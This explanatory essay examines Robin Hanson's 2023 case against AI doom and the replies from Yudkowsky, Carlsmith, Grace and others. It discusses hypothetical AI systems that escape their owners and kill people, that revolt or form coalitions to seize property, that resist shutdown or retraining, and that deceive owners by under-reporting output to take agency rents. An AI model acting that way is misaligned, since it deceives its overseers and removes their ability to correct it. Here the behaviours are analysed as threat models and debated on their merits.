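# Robin Hanson's "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" and its case against AI doom

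## What did Hanson argue in April 2023, and against whom?

The American economist Robin Hanson wrote the essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* to oppose a pause in AI research, which thousands of people had just demanded in an open letter. The online magazine Quillette published it on 14 April 2023. Hanson went through fears about AI, from those he thought reasonable to those he thought overwrought, and proposed legal or financial remedies for a few of them. He was most skeptical of the most dramatic fear, that a single AI system would rapidly improve itself, escape its owners' control and kill everyone.

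Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University, but he came to economics from computing. His university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His best-known opponent on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. The two had been arguing about sudden AI takeover since a debate in 2008, and Yudkowsky has not softened his position since. According to MIRI's own history, he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

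### The letter and the shutdown article

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March but seems to have become public on 29 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

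The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away even the fulfilling jobs, build minds that might one day replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Meanwhile, they wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large stores of computing power and make someone liable for the harm AI causes.

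Hanson described the Future of Life Institute's proposal a little more broadly than the institute did. He wrote of a six-month moratorium "on AI research progress", whereas the institute stated that it wanted to halt only the race towards ever larger models, not AI development in general. He put the number of signatures at ten thousand, and it has since passed thirty-one thousand.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argued, roughly, that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people, and that a system far more intelligent than humans that lacked such care would use the matter people are made of for something else. He expected humans who opposed it to lose, much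 as a ten-year-old loses to a chess engine. He thought there would be no second attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted to shut down the big computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

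Hanson answers the signatories and Yudkowsky together. He calls the people who make such demands "doomers", his word for those who think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity. His first objection is that the demands are premature, because the AIs of 2023 are too weak to do much harm and people know almost nothing about how later, more dangerous AIs will be built or used. He would rather deal with the problems once they are concrete. Yudkowsky takes the opposite view in his article, arguing that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing and that by the time the problem is concrete, it is too late to study it. Much of the later dispute is about whether the early failures will be visible and small enough to survive.

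### Othering, and the economist's alternative

Hanson begins by arguing that frightened people often unite against whatever scares them by declaring it dangerously different, which he calls "othering." He sees othering as partly a strategy. People who expect a conflict, or see a chance to dominate, present a united front and refuse to trade, negotiate or share ideas with outsiders as they do among themselves. Hanson thinks this strategy is usually a poor one. He argues that over the last few centuries, societies have mostly done better by drawing their enemies into trade than by trying to isolate, control or destroy them.

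Hanson's method is to treat AIs as workers in some contexts and as machines in others, and to apply ordinary economics to them. He anticipates the objection that AIs are too unlike anything before them for economic theory to hold, and replies that most of that theory was never specific to humans. It describes the abstract players of game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice), who always make the best possible move. If such a theory is useful for understanding imperfect humans, he sees no reason for it to fail with very capable machines. On this view, most fears of AI are familiar fears of losing contests for money and political power, with AIs as the competitors.

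### The future he thinks most likely

Before he takes up any single fear, Hanson sets out a baseline, and most of his answers depend on it.

Hanson begins by arguing that most innovation in biology and human history has come in small steps that add up to fairly steady progress. He grants that progress has sometimes been very fast, as in the industrial revolution and the computer age, but says that fast progress is seldom "lumpy", or concentrated in a few large jumps that change everything at once. He adds that for at least a century most change has also been lawful and peaceful, with theft and war playing a small part.

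Hanson next considers the suppliers. Large companies, non-profits and governments make most AIs, and he calls such organisations "superintelligent" already, because their members can together do thinking that no individual could. He had made the same comparison in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), posted on his blog Overcoming Bias on 3 March. There he conceded that leaders of big organisations take something for themselves at other people's expense, but argued that competition between organisations keeps the loss tolerable, so people mostly keep these superintelligences under control. He expects the same of AI, with many suppliers and, in any area, several rivals about as good as the best AI.

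Hanson also argues that law and competition push each supplier towards AIs that behave in a civil, lawful way and do what customers want. Testing and monitoring an AI costs little, he writes, while a firm whose product misbehaves has to pay for the damage and faces embarrassment. Its customers can also switch to another supplier.

Hanson calls the result "lawful capitalism", with rapid but mostly gradual change. He concedes that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways they cannot see, or harm everyone slightly through pollution, but he considers such cases rare. He declines to guess when AIs might turn from tools into conscious agents, because he thinks it would make little difference to the analysis.

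Hanson's premises depend on one another. If AI progress comes in small steps, no supplier gets far ahead, so rivals remain. A badly behaved AI would then lose its customers and face other AIs of similar strength. Small steps also give testers time to notice when something has gone wrong. A single very large jump would remove several of these protections together, which is why he cares so much about whether progress is lumpy.

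### From the reasonable fears to the overwrought

Hanson promises to move from the most reasonable fears to the least, though he does not rank them one by one.

He starts with misaligned values. On his baseline the makers and customers of an AI roughly choose its values, see those values in its everyday behaviour, and try it out in unusual situations. They also bear most of the cost when they get it wrong. The worst failures he pictures at this stage resemble a military coup, or managers who steal from a firm's owners: bad for those involved, seldom a threat to the rest of the world. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law to cover it, and perhaps require the organisation to carry insurance. (The signatories of the pause letter had asked for liability too, so on this point the two sides are closer than the tone of the essay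 suggests.)

Three broader worries follow, and Hanson gives each a short answer:

- AI may worsen existing evils such as inequality, environmental damage and police surveillance. He agrees that it may, and adds that it may equally help the people who are trying to cure them.
- Endless technical and social change may carry civilisation somewhere nobody wants to go. He says that a central power able to slow change across the whole world may be "worth considering", but that AI is not the root of this problem.
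- AI may produce irresistible advertising and propaganda. Teams of advertisers and game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades, he replies, and people cope by listening to competing persuaders and by trusting other teams to advise them.

He then turns to wealth and force. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else, which is almost everyone. As AIs become more valuable, the first two groups should gain relative to the third. If this happened suddenly, most people could be left without wages, and Hanson takes that danger seriously enough to propose a special kind of insurance against it. He also considers a violent revolt by AIs, and advises against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it. He acknowledges that most humans might die if a coalition of AIs and human allies went further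 and seized other people's property. But he thinks such a "grabby" revolution is possible with or without AI, and that fear of being punished, or of becoming the next target, deters it better than kindness does.

Even without violence, AIs might slowly come to hold most of the wealth, because they could be more patient than humans, more productive, or better protected from theft. They could also collect agency rents, the extra gains an agent can take because its employer cannot fully see or judge its work. Hanson expects owners to limit these rents with incentives, as they do with human managers. He accepts that humans might live comfortably but no longer run their own civilisation, and that many people would find this unacceptable even if the AIs had earned their position under today's rules. He thinks this change could happen within a lifetime if an economy of AIs grows much faster than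 the present one.

Hanson next draws on his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em is a computer emulation of a particular human's brain, and its owner could copy it and speed it up. Hanson thinks it plausible that ems will long remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks. If so, anyone who shares his view that ems are more human than other AIs should be less alarmed by the prospect of losing work and influence to machines.

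Late in the essay, Hanson turns to "foom", a sudden, self-driven rise of one AI system from modest ability to overwhelming power. He had polled his 77,000 Twitter followers, and most of those who answered named this as their main fear. In his scenario, an AI trying to improve itself finds a method far faster than any before. The method works for a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of gain. Along the way, the AI becomes an agent with its own goals, which change radically as it grows, until people are worth more to it as raw material than alive. Hanson puts the probability at much less than one percent, because too many unlikely things would have to happen together.

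Arjun Panickssery posted these passages on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day the essay appeared, and introduced them as the part where Hanson "dunks on foom". The title of his post, *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson, 2023-04-23*, gives a date for the essay that is nine days too late.

### Claims that belong to other texts

Hanson's arguments in this essay are easy to confuse with those in his other 2023 writing on AI. In April he called AIs "a new kind of descendant" and used the phrase "mind children". He made the stronger claim, that AIs are literally our descendants and that natural selection favours instincts to side with them, in a second Quillette essay in August, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He also wrote there that AIs were at least decades away from replacing humans at most job tasks. In April he had been vaguer, saying that AIs had a long way to go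 before they would have a big economic impact.

Hanson's April essay sketches a general liability rule for any AI failure that mainly harms outsiders. Partly in response to the calls for a pause, he also suggested special liability rules for harm from an AI that becomes powerful very quickly, an idea that another writer took up in the forum post *Foom liability*.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined Hanson's charge of othering at length in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", piecing the argument together from several of Hanson's posts. In passages Carlsmith quotes, Hanson says that the best single explanation for the whole disagreement over AI risk is that some people "other" the AIs more than others do, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as names for the attitude. The opening of the Quillette essay is milder. There Hanson says that part of the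 othering is probably prejudice against the very idea of a metal mind, and that "part of it is simply fear of change", made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. The claim that most fear of AI is really fear of the future comes from the title of a blog post he published in the same weeks.

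## Is fear of AI mostly fear of change and of unlike descendants?

In his blog post on fear of the future, Hanson argued that language models such as ChatGPT had given people an unusually vivid look at how strange the world may become, and that they disliked what they saw. But he thinks their descendants were going to be strange anyway, for three reasons:

- Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have documented in detail.
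- Over the last hundred thousand years cultures have changed greatly, at a pace that roughly followed technology and the economy.
- That pace will probably rise more than fifty-fold within the next century or so.

If change came fifty times faster than it does today, ten years would bring as much of it as five centuries do now. People would then share the world with more powerful descendants who held very different values. Hanson calls such descendants "unaligned", a word AI researchers use for machines. This process is called value drift, in which a society's values change over generations in ways that earlier generations did not choose.

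Hanson extrapolates his forecast of faster change from a few past accelerations. He says in a recent Info-Tech podcast interview (*Robin Hanson*) that humanity's capacity was doubling every 250,000 years around 20,000 years ago, every 1,000 years a millennium ago, and every 20 years in the last century. Values are harder to measure than output, so the claim that they changed as quickly is less well supported.

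### Conflict between generations

Hanson had made much the same argument in 2012, in a published reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They had warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy what people value as a side effect, unless someone programmed them to preserve it. The forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reproduces his reply in full. Hanson quotes their warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI", and says the concern still applies. He argues that values change faster when capacity grows faster, while lifespans stay the same or lengthen. Each generation therefore overlaps with younger, stronger ones that it has more reason to dislike.

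Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow progress until someone had worked out how to build machines with stable, desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", comparing it to rulers who sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. He doubted it was feasible and feared the concentration of power it would need, but granted that it was one of the options.

The person who reposted the comment replied that one could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design a "descendant", and nobody would conclude that it deserved the freedom we give a grandchild. Swapping in the word "descendant" shows only that the original warning was general. Hanson still has to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

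### Which difference carries the fear?

In the 2023 post, Hanson lists three differences between his default future and foom. In foom, people make their descendants from metal and mathematics instead of raising children. Change also comes much faster, at a speed he considers implausible. Finally, one AI changes instead of a whole world, and he concedes that this makes obsolete humans less likely to keep their property. His list omits the most obvious difference, that everyone now alive dies in the usual foom story.

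We can see how much each difference matters by starting from the default future and changing one thing at a time. In that future, biological grandchildren acquire alien values over several decades, many groups share power, and old people live off their investments.

| What changes | The resulting future | What it adds to the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Machines take the grandchildren's place, with the same values and at the same pace | Little, unless the machines feel nothing |
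| Speed | The grandchildren's values shift as far in five years as they otherwise would in fifty | Less time to object, adapt or correct a mistake |
| Number | One family or sect holds the new values and all the power | Nobody is left to restrain it |
| Killing | The grandchildren, still many and still slow to change, kill the old | Most of what people dread in foom |

If a single machine took charge within weeks but left everyone alive, safe and prosperous, many people would still object, because they had lost control or disliked what the machine did with the rest of the universe. But their fear would be different and smaller. Speed and control by a single machine seem to matter largely because they make killing easier and resistance harder. Hanson is probably right that being made of metal matters little in itself, but it doesn't follow that fear of AI is entirely fear of change.

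Hanson addresses killing in a note added to the post. He says that anyone who draws this line must believe that human descendants would spare their elders even after enormous cultural change, and he asks how sure they are. The question is fair, but history gives some reassurance. A commenter on the 2012 reply observed that people have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

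His answer about speed is weaker. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) asks why anyone should care about clock time rather than the pace of events as the main creatures of the period experience it. His own 2012 argument gives one reason, because human lives run on clock time and the conflict came from long lives overlapping with fast change. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave Hanson another reason in a conversation that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which is that an abrupt takeover leaves people much less chance to influence whatever replaces them.

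Lantz suggests that doomers could answer Hanson that they fear catastrophes in which a civilisation gets stuck for good, which he calls "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores." He adds that Hanson has his own catastrophe in mind, a world government that forbids expansion into space, so the two sides may be worried about the same kind of thing.

### Rivals or descendants?

Hanson sees AIs as another kind of descendant, so he needs to explain why people fear them much more than they fear human descendants. In his August 2023 essay for Quillette, he attributes this to an instinct. Evolution made people wary of strange and powerful others living alongside them, and he thinks this wariness is misplaced when directed at descendants. He counts as "genes" whatever codes for behaviour, which for at least ten thousand years has mostly meant culture. Under this definition, an AI that learns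 humour, law or a love of music from people carries their genes.

Hanson compares the fear of AI to a ban on leaving Earth, imposed in case people living in space one day outnumber those on Earth. Since nobody lives in space yet, the ban protects no one from a rival and only stops the descendants of Earth people from spreading. In the Info-Tech interview he adds that evolution makes people suspicious even of cousins who closely resemble them, but tolerant of descendants who differ a good deal.

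Even if all this is true, explaining a fear does not show that it is mistaken. People may inherit a fear of snakes, but some snakes are venomous. Hanson also has to show that AIs lack the dangerous traits people instinctively fear, which evolutionary psychology cannot establish.

It is also not obvious that people should want what evolution favours. Aaronson told Hanson that moral reasoning has to settle which loyalties to keep, and Hanson replied that evolutionary fit could be a moral reason. He had explained this idea to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, saying that people often cannot tell what they fundamentally want, so a theory that predicts one of their preferences gives them some reason to keep it. Even if he is right, the space analogy leaves room for caution. Hanson accepts that favouring one's own side might make sense once both sides exist,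 so someone who expects to share a world with AIs has good reason to be choosy while people are still deciding which AIs to build.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith gives the most careful treatment of the othering charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (January 2024). He reconstructs it roughly as follows. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder people, seize property, and have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks these expectations are false. If they are, the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

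Carlsmith first denies that fear of the different is always prejudice. If Bob differs from his neighbours in liking to murder people, they are right to worry about him gaining power. Tolerance has never required anyone to ignore such differences, and ethics has to draw lines somewhere, as it does in allowing people to eat apples but not babies. He adds that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and do not object to their running on silicon.

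One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it had missed part of the charge, which is that "othering" AIs also means assuming they will act as one side. The reader argued that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team, and perhaps AIs won't either. An AI planning a revolt would have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose it. Another reader objected that this argument assumes a supply of well-aligned AIs.

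Hanson expects AIs to be fairly human-like because their makers will shape them for human roles, and because law and social pressure will restrain them. Carlsmith finds this "under-argued" because he thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs trained to fit the human economy will have values like ours. Similarly, a good employee may love the work or only want the salary, and the employer may not learn which until the employee no longer needs the job.

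Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's other claim, that future humans will be stranger than people assume. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how much present-day values would horrify the ancient Greeks on reflection. But suppose Hanson is right, and human values would drift until people today would find the future worthless, even after full reflection. Carlsmith argues that this gives anyone who wants the future to have value a reason to steer it more, including by steering human descendants.

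Hanson would ask whether we aren't glad that the Greeks let us develop our own values. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of the process that produced them. If people accidentally created a future full of beings devoted to maximising suffering, those beings would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they had not made us more like them. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If argument could have persuaded him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

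But Hanson denies that argument has had much influence on how values change. On his account, the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection, but people today should follow their example and leave the future alone. Carlsmith wonders why that would be good. Hanson can answer him only by declining to judge the future by present values, and to some extent he does decline. Lantz paraphrases him as telling Mowshowitz that he finds such judgements very hard to make, though a future of vast uniformity would disappoint him.

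Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling future people, and notes that present-day AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing than choosing which new person comes into existence does. Hanson also doubts that anyone could control values indefinitely, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) would make it technically feasible to preserve chosen values for millions of years. If so, steering future values could work, but the permanent central control that Hanson fears would also be easier to build.

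### Grace and the ledger

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, put a simpler objection to Hanson in a recorded conversation that Lantz paraphrases. She thinks it would be bad if most of the long-run future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. She suggests that surface values change a great deal, but that humans may share core values, such as caring about happiness, because they are a particular kind of biological creature. An AI, by contrast, could value anything. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. He also says that AIs will probably inherit many human values, because acting as if they had them is the best way to succeed as products, and that children acquire their values under similar pressure.

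Grace's example of a bad outcome is an unfeeling process that only increases a number in a ledger. Hanson suggests giving every AI an "experience" module, since customers would pay for it. Grace doubts that anyone can add conscious joy so cheaply, and thinks customers might prefer some machines without it.

Hanson then asks how abstractly Grace holds her values. Someone might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survived, the loss of hip hop if music survived, or even the loss of music if something equally complex and skilful replaced it. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. This seems right, because a future with nothing they value would clearly be a loss even if the boundary of what matters is vague.

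Commenters on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a forum post about the conversation, disputed the comparison with children. One argued that upbringing works because human brains constrain what a child can learn, and that current AIs lack this constraint. Another defended Hanson's wider point that even AIs as well aligned as humans would speed up value drift, so solving alignment would not solve drift. Grace has not adopted Hanson's view and was still promoting her case that AI threatens human existence in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026).

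Hanson returned to her point about biology after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his summary, they argue that developers can learn little from training about what an AI will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill people. Hanson objects that this argument would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some say that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he replies that culture makes people quite pliable too. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA.

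Hanson's comparison between AIs and our human descendants works better over long time spans than short ones. The next few generations of humans will have nearly the same brains as we do, whatever happens to their culture. AIs don't share that biology, though learning from human writing gives them some similarity to us. The comparison becomes much more plausible over many thousands of years, if people redesign their bodies or live as brain emulations, but the people Hanson is arguing with mostly fear the first powerful AIs.

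### Hanson's own fear of drift

Since 2023 Hanson has himself come to fear a kind of value change. He explained his theory to Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. A culture's deepest norms cannot vary much among its members, so they improve mainly when whole cultures compete and some fail. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Cultures with bad customs soon suffered from war, famine or disease, and circumstances changed slowly. Nation-building then reduced these cultures to one or two hundred, and the world's elites now largely share one culture. Hanson thinks that with few cultures, weak selection and fast change, norms are drifting away from those that keep a society alive. He points to falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and halt innovation.

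*Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson as feeling "betrayed and adrift" about a culture he had loved and trusted. In The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson - A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview in Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" series, he warns that unless the present world order radically changes course, it is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive one.

None of this commits Hanson to the fears he criticised, since he still accepts descendants with unfamiliar values so long as competition keeps those values workable. But it weakens his 2023 argument that human descendants would become as alien as machines even without AI, because that argument depended on human culture speeding up enormously. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that innovation will stop for a few centuries after a little more than half a century's worth of progress at past rates,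 unless human-level AI or ems arrive first. On that forecast, the speedup would not happen without AI.

His new theory gives him another reason to want AI. Digital minds would face much stronger selection, because cheap copying would push their wages down to subsistence. He argues that if people keep AIs tied to human norms for safety, AIs cannot form separate cultures and the drift continues. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that people will regard AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic" and let capitalism shape their cultures.

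One reader of that post asked why humans should want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson addressed this kind of worry in his comments to Info-Tech, using an argument from his April essay. He expects the fear of becoming the next target to deter AIs that share law, finance and government with humans.

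## Which narrower fears did Hanson accept, and would his remedies work?

Hanson's most concrete fear is that AI could suddenly eliminate the wages most people live on. Respect for property would do little to help people who own almost none.

In the Quillette essay, Hanson assumes that his three groups (the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else) save at similar rates and lose similar shares to theft. Each group's wealth then depends on its income, and almost everyone in the third group earns that income by working.

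Hanson thinks most humans might starve if AI suddenly made their work worthless, unless there was enough charity. Suppose one household earns $30,000 a year in wages and $1,000 from savings, while another collects $31,000 in rent from land under a data centre. If AI makes the first household's work worthless, it has to live on $1,000 a year, while the second loses nothing. If the change took thirty years, the first household could save more, retrain or vote for higher taxes on the second, but if it took two, it might have to sell its home while all its neighbours were selling theirs.

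The groups overlap, since anyone with a pension fund probably owns a small stake in several AI companies, but few people could live on it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to bring ever-increasing inequality even without a sudden shift, with most of the gains going to patient, sophisticated investors.

### Insurance against losing most jobs

Hanson's remedy is "robots-took-most-jobs insurance". Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance each year of suddenly taking most jobs, and a worker wants a $300,000 payout if it does. The fair premium, at which the seller breaks even on average, is 1% of $300,000, or $3,000 a year.

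An ordinary insurer could not keep this promise. It can pay for car crashes because only a few of its customers crash in any one year, but this event would hit all of them at once. With a million customers, the insurer would collect $3 billion a year and then suddenly owe $300 billion.

Hanson's design solves this by setting the money aside beforehand. Someone puts $300,000 of global shares, bonds and property into a fund and splits it into two claims. The first pays out the whole fund if the event happens by a set date, and the second pays it out if the date passes without the event. The worker buys the first claim for about $3,000, and an investor buys the second for about $297,000. If the year passes without the event, the investor gets the whole fund, having paid 1% less than it was worth.

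The seller can therefore pay, but it may be hard to find enough sellers. Insuring 100 million workers would tie up $30 trillion of assets. Investors would also lose their whole investment just when owning capital mattered most, so they would probably want a bigger discount, and workers would pay more than $3,000.

The trigger could also leave workers without a payout. Hanson suggests paying if the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. This avoids arguments about which jobs AI took, but workers would get nothing if the share fell only to 12% or took fifteen years to fall below 10%. Workers who buy cover one year at a time also risk a sharp rise in price. If bad news raised the yearly chance of a payout to 20%, the same cover would cost $60,000. Buying claims with distant dates in advance reduces this risk but costs more at the start.

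The people who most need this insurance have the least money to spare for it. Hanson has estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, but that would replace only one year's pay. Replacing ten years' pay would cost $3,000 a year, a tenth of the worker's income. A smaller payout might be enough if an AI economy made the fund grow very quickly. Hanson suggests that technology firms could show their concern about AI by buying the insurance for their employees, and that cities or regions could then buy some for their residents.

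Hanson prefers this insurance to a basic income funded by local taxes on AI, because AI profits may be concentrated in a few places. A town with no AI industry would have no AI profits to tax, but its residents could still own claims on a global fund. This is a good argument against local taxes, but a weaker one against a tax that covers the places where the profits arise. A basic income also does not require poor people to plan ahead for an event they may never have considered. The insurance has attracted little interest so far, as Hanson remarked in January 2026, after Trammell and Patel's essay appeared.

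The job losses visible so far would not trigger a payout. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who move go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the United States, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend implied, mainly because employers are hiring fewer people. AI may explain only part of the gap, since interest rates rose and firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. If AI keeps reducing employment in this way, many people could lose income for years without the insurance paying anything.

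Finally, the claims are worth something only if courts still enforce them. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they would. He argues that if humans no longer supply useful work or military force, they will eventually lose control of the state that protects their property. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal ownership against a superintelligence to waving an index card at the sea. Mowshowitz also thinks that if voters did stay in control, the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone. Hanson's insurance is therefore most useful if property law survives but governments fail to share the gains.

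### Would AIs revolt?

In the milder of the two kinds of revolt Hanson considers, AIs seize only their own freedom. He thinks their owners would lose little, because AIs are easy to copy. If an AI costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3, people will make more copies until competition brings its earnings down to about $1. Owning the AI then brings in almost nothing beyond its running costs. Since an enslaved AI that resented its position might kill many people to escape, Hanson concludes that freeing it is a cheap precaution. He thinks the main danger is that people will be too frightened to free AIs.

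Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, support this with game theory. Under present law AIs are property, and an owner has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the owner's. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace.

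As an illustration with invented payoffs, suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other side stays peaceful (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that the two sides could trade. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, each gets 7 by staying peaceful, while a lone attacker still gets 5. Neither side then has a reason to attack a peaceful partner, though a side that expects an attack will still attack.

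Peace also depends on humans having something to sell. If trade with humans adds only 1 to the AIs' payoff, the AIs get 4 from peace, and attacking is again the better choice for them. Salib and Goldstein answer that even AIs that are better at everything might leave some work to humans to concentrate on more valuable tasks, but they admit that these rights are "not a panacea".

The other kind of revolt is the grabby revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes other people's property as well. Many people think humans rarely do this because they care about each other, and that AIs may not care. Hanson replies that economists mostly credit legal punishment and social disapproval. A successful coalition also has to worry that its members will next turn on one another. He points out that working adults could kill all retirees and take their savings, yet they don't.

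The example of pensioners is weaker than it looks. Most workers expect to be old one day, so they have a selfish reason to protect pensioners, and many have parents they love. AIs don't have the same selfish reason to protect humans, because they will never become human.

Guive Assadi offers a better example in *The case for AI property rights*, last revised in January 2026. The other 49 American states could easily seize Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars excluding federal property. Assadi thinks they don't partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would suffer badly. He expects AIs that own property to leave humans' property alone for similar reasons, even once human labour is worthless.

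This argument is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that freeing AIs would cost little. If competition keeps free AIs' pay close to their running costs, most will save very little and have little property to protect, but Assadi's deterrent works best on AIs that have become rich.

Carlsmith has a more basic doubt about whether humans could carry out the punishments Hanson relies on as a threat. He thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the laws and social pressures protecting humans will still work once AIs hold most of the hard power. If AIs run the police and the army, humans can punish them only with the help of other AIs.

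The reader who compared AIs to clever people answered that such help would be available. An AI trained to catch other AIs lying has no obvious reason to change sides just because the liar is also an AI, and even copies of one model need not act together. The reader who doubted that there would be enough well-aligned AIs added that, without enough of them, the result for humans might be the same whether or not the AIs united. Several hostile coalitions fighting over land and electricity could be as deadly as one.

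The historical evidence partly supports both sides. Assadi notes that conquerors usually left some property in local hands. The clearest case he gives of conquerors gaining by taking everything is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a far more powerful society suddenly met a small, isolated one. He concludes that humans are much safer if many different AIs join mixed organisations gradually. That seems right, but then Hanson's reassurance about revolts depends heavily on his forecast of gradual change.

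### Harm to outsiders

For accidents and misbehaviour that fall short of revolt, Hanson relies on liability law. Suppose a safety test costs a company $5 million and prevents expected losses of $2 million to the company and $20 million to strangers. The company saves money by running the test only if it has to compensate the strangers.

A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage. The compulsory insurance Hanson suggests would help, because the insurer adds its own money and has a reason to inspect the company's work. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer too, and the worst ones would leave no one alive to sue. Salib and Goldstein add that rules meant to hold people accountable will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight. They also think that threatening the AI itself would achieve little if it already expects its owner to switch it off.

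In a comment on Panickssery's link post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described a danger that Hanson leaves out. He thinks Hanson treats AIs either as obedient tools or as independent beings with their own interests, whereas the most dangerous AIs of the near future may fall in between, like the henchmen in a crime film. In his example, a government in a crisis orders a cyberwarfare AI to reduce an enemy's ability to do damage. The AI follows the order literally, breaks into power stations, dams and traffic systems, and kills millions of people within hours. The enemy then releases its own AI.

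Hanson's remedies do not fit this case well. The AI wants no freedom, so giving it rights would change nothing. A government at war is also unlikely to compensate its enemy's citizens, and such a government has no customers who could switch to a competitor. Hanson mentions that armies may put AI into weapons, but he treats this as an old problem that AI might make worse.

### Agency rents

AIs could also take wealth from people without breaking into anything. An AI that runs a factory might make 100 units of a product, report 95, and use the other five for its own purposes. If its owner cannot check, those five units are an agency rent. Hanson says economists have found no evidence that such rents grow with the difference in intelligence between the AI and its owner.

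Hanson made this case at greater length in an earlier blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that AIs would pursue easily measured targets, such as profit, until people could no longer influence where society was going. Hanson finds it plausible that the rents AIs take would grow roughly in proportion to what they produce, so AIs that produced twice as much would take about twice as much, and their owners would still gain. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, results are harder to measure, or agents can coordinate more easily, but they have not found that cleverer agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in those models are still modest.

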